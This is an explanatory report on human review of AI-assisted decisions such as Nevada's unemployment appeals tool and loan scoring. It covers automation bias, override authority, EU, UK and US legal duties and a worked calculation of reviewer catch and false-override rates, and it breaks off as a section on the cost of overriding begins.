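# Human oversight of AI decisions after a change: reviewer competence, automation bias and override authority

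## What human oversight consists of, and five changes that can weaken it

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system's outputs and can correct, reject or stop them. Hospitals, banks and public agencies rely on it where a wrong output could harm someone's finances, health or liberty, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems classed as high-risk. A reviewer checks an output before or after it takes effect. How well reviewers do this depends on their number, their skill, the time they have and what happens to them when they disagree with the AI, all of which an organisation can change without changing the AI.

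### From a recommendation to a decision

Nevada's employment department has bought a Google-run AI tool for appeals by people who were refused unemployment benefit, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The appeal hearing takes place over Zoom. The AI compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then produces a recommended decision, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits* explains that the tool can recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim.

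If the AI recommends denial, a referee, the state employee who decides such appeals, now has to verify the findings and the law behind them. If she agrees, she signs and the refusal stands. If she disagrees, the agency revises the document and investigates what happened, according to TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI*.

Officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes, while the process without AI takes from ten minutes to several hours. The referee's review then adds ten to thirty minutes. The contract requires 90 percent of the tool's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. During tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said that both faults were fixed. A tool that only just met the contract's requirement would still get one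 ruling in ten wrong, and the referee's review is meant to catch those errors.

Most of the subject's terms apply to this case. If the referee changes the refusal to an approval, that is an override, which means replacing or rejecting the AI's recommendation. She has override authority if she can do this in practice, without needing permission that is hard to get and without suffering for it. The escalation path is the route the file takes if she has doubts and refers it to someone more senior. The approval boundary is the rule that decides which AI outputs need a person's approval. Nevada requires a signature on every ruling, but a state would have a different boundary if it sent approvals out automatically and showed referees only the refusals.

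*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening, or noticing and acting. It adds that oversight has to be deliberate, which means someone must assign the role, train the person and give the role a place in the organisation. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports on an earlier seminar that several of the same researchers attended. One working group there held that training, design and organisational conditions are not themselves oversight, though oversight cannot work without them. An organisation can therefore truthfully say that its oversight arrangements are unchanged while it removes what they depend on.

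### How reviewers go wrong

The best-known failure is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system over other evidence. It leads reviewers to act on a wrong recommendation (a commission error) or miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error).

Both terms come from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. Three quarters of those using an automated checklist followed its incorrect instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning. With a traditional checklist, a quarter shut down the wrong engine. The paper's example of an omission error is a pilot on autopilot who lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter reading clearly differs from the flight plan.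 For the referee, a commission error would be signing a refusal that rests on the wrong statute, and an omission error would be overlooking an employer's late filing because the draft doesn't mention it.

Reviewers can also make the opposite error and reject an automated recommendation that is right. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, often sets in after people have watched the system make a mistake. For example, a referee who caught a bad citation in one draft may later rewrite a sound one. Measures that only make reviewers more suspicious therefore risk replacing automation bias with algorithm aversion.

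Jovchevski and colleagues further divide automation bias by what the reviewer does with contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, she never looks at it. For example, she signs the draft without opening the file, which contains a doctor's letter that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, she reads the letter and sees the contradiction, but signs anyway because she trusts the tool more than the letter or her own reading of it. They regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as misplaced deference.

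Jovchevski and colleagues' main evidence that the strong form exists is a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for an AI recommendation that contradicted it. This improved 29 estimates and spoiled 38 that had been right, and those 38 were about 7 percent of all the AI-assisted estimates. A sceptic can reply that an expert who is unsure of herself and defers to a good system is being sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues answer with the example of a loan officer who defers to a scoring system on a gig worker, even though he knows that its data underrepresent gig workers. That knowledge gave him a reason not to defer, however unsure he was.

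That answer works for the loan officer, but it may not cover the pathologists. Their changes of mind helped nearly as often as they hurt, and they may have had no way to tell which samples the AI would get wrong. A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, also cited, is stronger evidence. Among players who had judged a partner very likely to opt out, 6 percent cooperated in the control group, compared with 44 percent when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged them to. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

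Many wrong approvals do not involve automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues use the term only when the reviewer could realistically have used contrary evidence, so it excludes errors forced by an unreasonable workload. It also excludes deference out of self-protection. They cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because the tools lowered the professional risk of a decision. A course on automation bias will therefore do little to help a referee who has four minutes per file.

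### Four conditions for a review that works

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and derives four conditions that a reviewer needs to meet.

A reviewer needs epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the case, the system and her own options to see that something is wrong and how to fix it. She also needs causal power, meaning her action changes the outcome. She lacks it if the stop button does nothing or if nobody considers her objection. She needs self-control, the ability to decide what to do and carry it out, which she can lose through lack of sleep or work too dull to hold a normal person's attention. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk. A reviewer who mainly wants to clear her queue lacks them.

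Sterz and colleagues hold that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions, each to a degree that suits the setting, so strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. A knowledgeable referee in Nevada, for example, protects nobody if she cannot change the ruling. Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because it contributes through the four conditions, mainly by helping a reviewer see what is wrong and use the power she has.

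The first three conditions also make up their definition of moral responsibility, so an organisation that takes away a reviewer's power loses its grounds for blaming her. One experiment suggests that the conditions also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system whose failure ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and also felt less knowledgeable. These are self-reports, so they do not show that the participants knew less. But a reviewer who feels that she lacks both knowledge and a say in the decision has little reason to check it carefully.

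The four conditions come from argument and a reading of several literatures. Nobody has measured how much of each is enough, and Sterz and colleagues explicitly leave that question aside. The conditions are most useful for identifying what a given change takes away.

### Five changes and what each one damages

The review population is the people who do the reviewing, including how many there are, what they know and who employs them. Large technology companies often hire subcontractors to check posts that software has flagged. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes moderators at these subcontractors who judge violent or abusive material within seconds, often without mental health support. Such work wears down self-control. Losing experienced staff damages epistemic access, because fewer people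 remain who can tell when a file is wrong. This concern underlies a dispute at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where officials insist that AI will not replace human claims processors. Robles (2026) reports in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* that Democrats in Congress worry about staffing levels, and that one of them, Nikki Budzinski, said some employees report incorrect information from the claims tools.

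A change to the escalation path can weaken a reviewer's causal power. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, got an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because the algorithm didn't account for the patient's leukaemia. She had the knowledge to judge the case, but hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*.

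Senior staff can support a reviewer's override as well as block it. Scientific American describes a nurse named Hart, whose charge nurse responded to an AI sepsis alert by telling him to give intravenous fluids to a patient with failing kidneys. The fluid could have ended up in the patient's lungs. Hart refused, and a physician stepped in and ordered a different treatment. But the physician had only overheard the argument, and a hospital cannot rely on that as an escalation path.

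A heavier workload leaves reviewers less time per case, which reduces their epistemic access first. A Nevada referee who spent thirty minutes on each draft could review 16 in an eight-hour day, while one who spent ten minutes could review 48. *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals*, by Okemwa, quotes Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, who told Gizmodo that the promised savings appear only "if the review is very cursory". Tired reviewers also lose self-control, and performance targets can distort reviewers' intentions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients by automated data matching, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many sent them out without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to performance targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

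Training affects more of the conditions than anything else an organisation controls. Sterz and colleagues think it can support all four, especially when trainees practise on real system errors. A lack of training weakens epistemic access first, because people who don't understand a system's output can hardly tell when it is wrong. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. The EDPS reports that they often lacked the training to interpret the scores, and that some followed them uncritically.

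Unlike the other changes, moving the approval boundary can improve oversight. Sterz and colleagues give the example of hiring software that sets aside applicants whom the AI has clearly evaluated fairly, so that the reviewer can spend her time on the rest. This improves her epistemic access to the cases she sees, but removes her causal power over those she no longer sees. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that states including Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in technology that analyses food-assistance cases and flags potential problems. If a state's caseworkers then looked only at flagged cases, a mistake the software missed would not reach anyone who could correct it.

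### Authority on paper

Several of these changes leave the reviewer's formal powers intact, but reviewers can have such powers and rarely use them, as happened in Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the scheme's end. This was mostly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the change. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

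The advisers' reasons for rarely overruling the algorithm show that they had lost authority. The 1 percent figure alone would not show this, because advisers who agreed with an excellent algorithm would also rarely overrule it. The advisers still had the formal power to overrule it, so a rule book is poor evidence of whether reviewers have authority in practice.

Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award submission, says the department's referees "retain complete decision-making authority". It also credits the tool with cutting turnaround by up to 75 percent, a figure that calls for some caution because The Nevada Independent later described the tool as still weeks from launch and being tested on old appeals. A referee who agrees with the AI only has to sign, while disagreement leads to a revision and an inquiry. The inquiry is how the agency would find and fix a fault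 in the tool, but it could also teach referees that signing is less trouble. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand if they fear they cannot justify the change. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece, technology executive Tony Bader calls oversight "ceremonial" once managers must defend every departure from the algorithm. Whether Nevada's referees will feel this pressure depends on how the agency conducts its inquiries and whether it ever asks about the drafts they signed.

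### When the AI changes and the review does not

The five changes all happen on the human side, but the AI can change too, through an update or through model drift, a decline in performance over time that Gaube and colleagues count among the main risks of these systems. A review that was once adequate can then become inadequate even though nobody has altered it. If the Nevada tool slipped from 90 percent correct to 80, the same referee with the same half hour would face twice as many wrong drafts, and she would still have the habits she formed when the tool was more accurate.

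Cases like the ones above show how a review can weaken, but rarely by how much or whether the decisions changed as a result. To measure the effect, researchers can use calculations, which estimate how many errors reviewers would miss under stated assumptions, and experiments, which vary one condition at a time but seldom put anyone's career at stake. Records from deployed systems give the override rate, the share of all reviewed outputs that reviewers change. A low rate could mean that the AI is accurate or that reviewers are afraid to override it. Before-and-after studies follow a real workplace through a change and have to rule out the effects of anything else that happened in the same period. Investigations usually start after someone has been harmed, so they cover reviews that failed and not those that worked. The test for each kind of evidence is whether it shows that a change in the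 review changed the decisions.

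## What the law requires of reviewers, and when a change reopens the question

Suppose a lender has twenty people who check an AI system's recommendations to approve or refuse loans. They receive 800 files in an eight-hour day, so each reviewer has 40 files and twelve minutes for each. The lender then halves the team without changing the software or the form that reviewers sign. Each remaining reviewer now has 80 files a day and six minutes for each.

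The lender's duties to its customers or a regulator after this cut depend on where it operates. The European Union's AI Act builds on product safety law, so many of its duties concern the system and the company that developed it. In the UK, the lender's duties depend on whether a person took a real part in each decision. To keep its tool outside Colorado's new law, a company whose staff saw an AI score will have to show that the staff reached their own view.

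### The AI Act's duties on providers and deployers

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. A lender that buys its software is a deployer. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the 2024 text, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system. A reviewer's power to reverse a decision therefore depends partly on how the software is built. Software that sent refusal letters before a reviewer could open the file would not meet this requirement, however well the lender had trained her.

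Article 26(2) bears most directly on the lender's cut. A deployer must choose people with the competence, training and authority that the task requires, and must give them "the necessary support". The duty has no end date, so on an ordinary reading, a lender that starts with well-supported reviewers and later reduces their time can breach it without changing the software.

The breach would be hard to prove because the article does not quantify "necessary", and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures indicated by the provider. The lender would argue that six minutes is enough for an experienced loan officer, and a regulator would need evidence that it is not. With that evidence, the regulator could fine the lender up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

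Article 27 is the clearest example of a duty that a change in human review can trigger even when the AI stays the same. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before they first use a high-risk system, they must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights, and the assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight. If they later consider that this description or any other required element has changed or is out of date, they must update it.

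The duty to update the assessment is fairly weak, though. The deployer judges for itself whether anything has changed, and then only has to correct a document, which is much easier than restoring a review. Whether the document needs correcting also depends on how the lender first worded it. Halving the team makes the assessment wrong if the lender wrote that twenty reviewers spend twelve minutes on each file, but not if it wrote that trained staff review every recommendation. The Act's list of fines for deployers covers Article 26 but not Article 27, so any penalty for an outdated assessment depends on national law.

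The Act attaches heavier consequences to a "substantial modification". This is a change to an AI system, after it has gone on the market, that the provider's original conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change takes on a provider's duties, and the system needs a new conformity assessment. Halving a team of reviewers doesn't fit the definition, because the lender has changed only its staff. One could argue that removing reviewers affects compliance, since human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, but the definition still requires a change to the system.

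Moving the approval boundary is a harder case. A system's intended purpose includes the conditions of use set out in the provider's instructions. If those instructions describe a tool that helps loan officers decide, a lender that starts sending out small-loan refusals no officer has read is departing from them, which Article 26(1) forbids. A regulator could also argue that the lender has given the system a new purpose.

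None of this binds the lender yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in summer 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final text, the obligations for uses such as credit scoring and hiring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, they start on 2 August 2028.

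A system that is on the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that bought its system in 2026 could therefore halve its number of reviewers in 2028 without bringing the system under those rules, including Article 26(2), because it would have changed only the review process and not the system itself.

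### Who controls the causes of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, even for systems the Act covers, it gives the main duty on automation bias to the wrong party. The explicit duty to keep reviewers aware of the bias falls on providers, but the bias occurs in the deployer's offices. The psychological research that Laux and Ruschemeier review attributes it to tiredness, workload, training, accountability and the social environment, as well as to the design of the screen. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and they found no explanation for this in its legislative history.

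A provider controls little beyond the screen and the instructions. The lender's supplier could display a notice about over-reliance above every recommendation, but the notice would be the same whether reviewers had twelve minutes per file or six.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will stop at such a notice. They argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a provider that never checks whether its warnings work has not complied. They also think it plausible to read Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that deployers too must make reviewers aware of the bias as far as they control its causes, which would include workload. This is an interpretation, however, and the text of Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

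They also worry about the opposite error, in which reviewers reject good recommendations. To protect itself under Article 14, a provider could design its system to make reviewers doubt its results, for example by telling them that a result may be unreliable. Reviewers would then overturn more correct results, which would harm the deployer and the affected applicants, while the provider could still point to its compliance.

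Awareness is also hard to enforce because it is a state of mind. One wrong signature does not show that a reviewer was biased. Psychologists usually establish a bias from many observations, mostly in experiments, and re-enacting a workplace for a court would cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers had been told and the time stamps on their decisions. In the lender's case, the time stamps would probably be the best available evidence because they would show how long each file stayed open before and after the cut.

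An expert would also need to know what the reviewer should have decided, which is sometimes unclear to everyone. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The system selects 30 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men, a ratio of 75 percent, so it fails the provider's test. But if ten women and ten men applied, the system selected three women and four men, and a reviewer could reasonably call the process fair. If a court cannot say whether the reviewer was wrong to accept those selections, it can hardly find that automation bias led her to accept them.

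They propose that the technical standards being prepared under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, and ideally bind deployers as well as providers. The most thorough version would test every oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they concede that legislators and standards bodies will be reluctant to accept the expense. A checklist would be cheaper, but the lender could follow it and monitor its reviewers' workload without knowing whether 80 files a day is too many.

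Some systems in sensitive areas also fall outside these duties because the provider judges that they pose no significant risk, which keeps them out of the high-risk category. One permitted ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers make this judgement themselves, without an authority checking it beforehand, and that the Act sets no standard for the human reviewer. If a deployer later reduced that review to a formality, the ground for the exemption would no longer hold, and the provider might never find out.

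European lenders already face an older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It protects people from decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and consent. In a case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice looked beyond the bank employee's formal decision on the loan. On Laux and Ruschemeier's account, the test is whether the score was decisive for the outcome, even if the employee had the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a deployer can fulfil Articles 14 and 26(2) of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. A lender whose hurried staff follow the score could therefore come under Article 22 years before the AI Act's rules apply to it.

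### When a decision becomes solely automated in the UK

Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which replaced the old Article 22 in February 2026, put a version of this test into British statute. A decision counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If it also has legal or similarly significant effects, special safeguards apply. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published the draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* on 31 March 2026. It gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example of a significant effect.

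Under the draft, meaningful involvement requires that a person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome. The reviewer should be able to influence that outcome and have the discretion and authority to alter it. She should also have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should take into account the data and factors behind the decision. Someone who only designed the system or entered the data does not count.

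Most of this matches the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues derived from theory, particularly knowledge of the case and the power to change the result. The draft's list does not mention fatigue or the reviewer's own motives. It also does not mention time, which reviewers need to take the relevant data into account.

Decisions can become solely automated in law because human review has gradually weakened. At twelve minutes a file, the lender's reviewers read the application and sometimes change the result, so the safeguards for automated decisions don't apply. As the time shrinks, reviewers read less and sign more. At some point they are just passing on the system's answer, and the decisions have become solely automated, although nobody has changed the software or announced a new policy.

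After that point, Article 22C requires the lender to tell applicants about such decisions and to let them put their case, contest the result and obtain human intervention. A lender that cut reviewers to save money therefore still needs some to handle objections. It can usually keep making the decisions, but the law is stricter if they rest even partly on special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. The lender then needs either the applicant's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal ground together with a substantial public interest. If it has neither, cutting the review has made its decisions unlawful.

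The ICO's draft applies the criteria to each decision separately, so when an organisation moves its approval boundary, any decision that staff no longer review has no meaningful human involvement. If staff check one file in ten, the other nine have none, and the draft says expressly that occasional spot checks are not enough. The effect of a heavier workload is harder to classify because it makes every review slightly worse, and the draft sets no minimum time for a meaningful review. Article 22D lets ministers define by regulation what does and does not count as meaningful involvement, and they could use it to set a clearer threshold.

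For now, each organisation makes the first judgement about whether its own human involvement is meaningful, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, on recruitment tools, found that most employers believed a human was meaningfully involved when the evidence indicated otherwise. Under the draft guidance, organisations should record how the human took part. A lender that kept such records before and after its cut could compare them.

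### Colorado's presumption that a visible score mattered

Colorado has moved away from the European model. Its 2024 AI law would have required impact assessments, risk-management programmes and reasonable care. SB 26-189, which replaced that law in May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops all three requirements in favour of disclosure, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. The new law will therefore not require a Colorado lender to update an impact assessment when it halves its team.

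The quality of the review may also affect whether the law applies. SB 26-189 applies when an AI output "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about a loan, a job, a home or public benefits. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. A company whose staff reach their own conclusions can argue that its tool meets neither condition and that the company therefore has no duties under the law.

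The rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 make this argument harder. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. If a system produces a score, ranking or recommendation about a person, and the company reviews it before or during the decision, the state presumes that it materially influenced the decision. The company can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided:

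- she independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output;
- she had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- she had the authority to conduct her own review;
- she had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the company made a decision that differed from the output also counts. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else.

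For the lender, this is the most demanding of the regimes, at least as written. Time is on the list, so halving the team directly weakens the lender's case. The lender would have to prove that its reviewers had enough time, and it holds the records. The attorney general would not have to prove that any reviewer was biased or unaware of her bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect to be a difficulty in enforcing the European rule.

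The weight given to reviewers' departures from the AI's output is more questionable. A company with an excellent AI may have few overrides to show, and if its lawyers need examples, it could encourage reviewers to make unnecessary ones. Wrong overrides would count as much as right ones unless someone checks them.

Business groups attacked an earlier version of the presumption. The August draft offered two alternative standards, which according to Byte Back (2026) differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains that under both standards, the presumption also required the output to be consistent with the final outcome. The October draft kept that condition. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026)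 objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that the condition confused correlation with causation. Crenshaw argued that it would cover a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds, so the rule would penalise accuracy and give companies less reason to pay for a human review.

Crenshaw is right that agreement is poor evidence of influence, but that doesn't make the presumption a bad idea, because a reviewer with independent grounds can rebut it. The reviewer's employer can no longer assert independence without records. Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption applies if the company reviewed the output, and disagreement with the output is now a ground for rebuttal. If the consistency condition has been removed altogether, the Chamber got rid of the words it disliked, but the presumption is now wider.

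Civil society groups made the opposite objection. In comments submitted in October, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay warned that many of the draft rules would let companies go on avoiding responsibility. The statute itself has at least one such loophole. The bill text from the Colorado General Assembly exempts systems that only summarise, organise or present information for human review and produce no score, ranking or recommendation. A summary can mislead a reviewer even without a score. If it leaves out the payslip that proves an applicant's income, a reviewer who has six minutes and doesn't open the file will refuse the loan.

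### Appeals and enforcement in Colorado

If the law covers the lender's tool, a refusal starts several deadlines, including 30 days to send the applicant a disclosure explaining what part the tool played. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also required the disclosure to describe any human reviewer's role, and one of its model notices states that a human reviewer "verified the outcome of the decision". The draft required the notice to be accurate, so a lender that used such a sentence would have to check it after the cut, because it would be false if reviewers had stopped verifying outcomes.

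The applicant can then ask for a human to reconsider. The statute grants this only where it is commercially reasonable, but MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the August draft presumed in favour of a review when someone had suffered a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need. According to the law firm Seyfarth, that draft required the reviewer to have training and the authority to change the outcome and, where feasible, to be independent of the person who first decided and not that person's subordinate. Staney reports that under the adopted rules, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. Crenshaw had objected to the October draft, arguing that the statute requires only a trained person with the authority to override the decision.

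An independent reviewer who works without the AI should be much less prone to automation bias than a colleague who sees its recommendation. But she sees few cases, because applicants have to suspect an error and ask for a review, and nobody appeals when the lender approves a loan it should have refused. A lender can therefore have a good appeals process and still have a first review that catches very few errors.

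It is also unclear when enforcement of these rules will begin. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 law (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Accounts of what happened on 27 April differ. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the attorney general agreed to a stay of enforcement, while KPA's *Colorado Workplace Compliance News* calls it a temporary restraining order. The suspension has outlasted the 2024 law. As of 3 December 2026, according to Staney, enforcement was on hold until two weeks after the judge rules, and the adopted rules were not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, companies get 60 days to fix a violation, and individuals gain no new right to sue.

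California's rules for automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they apply more narrowly, only when a business uses a system to "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning the system decides without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other information relevant to the case, and has the authority to decide differently as a result. A business whose reviewers meet this test is outside the rules, whereas in Colorado a tool that only assists a decision can be covered. A weakened review would therefore have much the same effect in California as in the UK. Once the lender's staff stop analysing the files, its decisions come within the rules, and it must, with some exceptions, offer applicants either a way to opt out of the automated process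 or an appeal to a human.

### What none of the rules puts a number on

All of these regimes call for a reviewer who understands the AI's output and has the authority to change the result. They therefore deal best with a change that completely removes that understanding or authority. If the lender told its staff that they could no longer alter a refusal, it would struggle to comply with Article 26(2) once that applied, the ICO's criteria, and both states' tests, regardless of how many errors had got through.

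The laws set few standards for gradual changes. Only Colorado's list mentions time, and its standard is what was "reasonably necessary". No regime sets a maximum caseload, a minimum review time or a catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that reviewers must correct. Nevada's contract for its unemployment appeals tool does set a minimum accuracy, but only for the AI itself.

A minimum review time that suits loan files would make no sense for X-rays, and a company could meet it by leaving files open on the screen. But whether the lender's six minutes still counts as "necessary support", "meaningful involvement" or "reasonably necessary" time depends on how many wrong recommendations reviewers catch in six minutes and how many they caught in twelve. A lender that has never measured this cannot show that its review is still adequate after the cut, and a regulator without the same figures will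 find it hard to show that it is not.

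## How many errors a review catches: theory and a worked calculation

Whether the lender's review still works at six minutes a file depends on the catch rate and the false override rate, which is the share of the AI's correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. The calculation below shows how these rates affect the final decisions. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a published model.

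### What a review corrects and what it spoils

Let e be the AI's error rate, d the catch rate and f the false override rate. A decision that is still wrong after the review is either an AI error that reviewers missed or a correct output that they spoiled, so:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the final error rate would be e. Review lowers that rate only if reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil, that is, if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f.

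At 800 files a day, the lender receives 10,000 files in two and a half working weeks. Suppose the AI is wrong on 4 percent of them, or 400 files, and right on the other 9,600. Reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, so they correct 240 and miss 160. They also wrongly change 2 percent of the correct outputs, which adds 192 errors. After review, 352 decisions are wrong, 48 fewer than if nobody had reviewed the files.

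The 192 spoiled decisions illustrate why Gaube and colleagues want oversight to reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI. With a catch rate of 60 percent, this review stops helping once the false override rate reaches 2.5 percent. A better AI lowers that limit. If an update cut the AI's error rate to 3 percent and the reviewers' catch and false override rates stayed the same, they would correct 180 errors and spoil 194 correct outputs. The reviewed decisions would then contain 314 errors, compared with 300 from the AI alone.

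The formula treats every error as equally harmful, which is rarely true. It also assumes that overriding a wrong output produces a right one. That holds when the only options are to approve or refuse, but a reviewer who has to set a sum of money can replace one wrong figure with another.

### Two teams with the same override rate

The reviewers in this example changed 432 outputs, 240 rightly and 192 wrongly, an override rate of 4.32 percent. A weaker team that caught only 12 percent of the errors and wrongly changed 4 percent of the correct outputs would also make 432 overrides, but 48 would be right and 384 wrong. That would leave 736 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as with the better team and 336 more than with no review.

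A manager who tracked only the override rate could not tell these teams apart. If halving the staff turned the better team into the weaker one, the rate would stay at 4.32 percent. To see the difference, someone would have to check both whether the overrides were right and whether reviewers missed errors in the files they left alone.

### Changing who approves an override and which files need review

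Suppose the lender now requires a manager to approve every override, and the manager refuses half of them regardless of merit. Only 120 of the right overrides and 96 of the wrong ones take effect, which leaves 376 wrong decisions and halves the benefit of the review. With the weaker team, the same manager would improve the result, reducing wrong decisions from 736 to 568 by blocking half of the team's overrides.

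A senior reviewer who reads the files could do better than either. If she approved 90 percent of the better team's correct overrides and only half of its wrong ones, 280 decisions would be wrong. She could not correct the 160 errors that nobody had noticed. If her refusals led reviewers to stop proposing changes, there would be more such errors.

Changing the approval boundary can raise or lower the number of wrong decisions. Suppose the lender reviews only 20 percent of the files, and reviewers keep the same catch rate and false override rate. If those 2,000 files contain 70 percent of the AI's errors, 266 decisions are wrong, far fewer than under full review. This is because reviewers see fewer correct outputs that they could override by mistake. If the 2,000 files contain only 30 percent of the errors, 366 decisions are wrong. Reviewing only these files leaves fewer wrong decisions than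 full review if they contain at least about 36 percent of the errors.

So a narrower boundary is not always worse, but using one well depends on knowing where the errors are. An AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide to where they are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent.

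Also reviewing the unselected files gives some protection against a bad selection. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of American food-assistance cases in which an AI flags likely payment errors. When staff reviewed only the flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions reached the target if the AI detected every error it could, and 17 if it detected fewer. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, the numbers were 27 and 25, so the AI's misses mattered less. The combined review was more vulnerable to staff failing to correct errors the AI had flagged, because flagged cases got no further check.

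### What an override costs the reviewer

So far we have treated d and f as fixed traits of a team. But a reviewer who suspects an error still has to decide whether to act, and her employer can make acting easier or harder.

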